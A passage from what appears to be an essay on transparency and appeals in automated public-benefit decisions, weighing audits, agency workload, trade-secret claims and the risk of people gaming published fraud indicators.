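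An audit does not need a claimant, so it can find people who received no decision, such as the veterans whose claims sat among the unidentifiable mail. But auditors usually cannot order payment. Audits and court cases work best together, because an audit can supply the error rate that a court needs under the *Eldridge* test, and the court can make the agency act on it.

### Cost, gaming and trade secrets

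Agencies object that better notices and easier appeals will overwhelm them. This objection has become stronger because, as Boughey (2026) observes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Someone who once gave up at a blank appeal form can now produce a five-page letter in a minute. Chaney accepts that a large number of reviews could burden the government and would exempt some low-risk decisions.

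Some of that extra work comes from justified complaints that people previously could not write, and an agency should not count it as waste. Clear letters should also prevent some appeals, since a claimant who sees correct figures and a clear rule has little reason to object. Staff could correct wrong figures quickly, leaving formal appeals for disputes about law or judgement. The danger is that an agency screens appeals too strictly, as TennCare did.

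Trade secrets are now a much weaker ground for withholding information in Europe. In Dun & Bradstreet, the CJEU held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the material to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. National law may not impose a general bar on access to such material. The trade secret argument is even weaker for public benefits, because a contractor's code implements rules that the public already has a right to read.

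The risk of gaming is a better argument for secrecy, but it applies to only some of what agencies withhold. Knowing that the income limit is $1,600 doesn't help anyone cheat, but a fraud gang could learn from a published list of risk indicators that it should register its invented families near the nursery. Chaney would allow exceptions for gaming and commercial confidentiality but keep them to a minimum.

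The Dutch model shows why a secret model needs an outside check, since even the data protection regulator at first got an incorrect answer about the use of nationality. An agency can reasonably keep its indicators from claimants if an independent auditor can inspect the model itself instead of relying on the agency's description.
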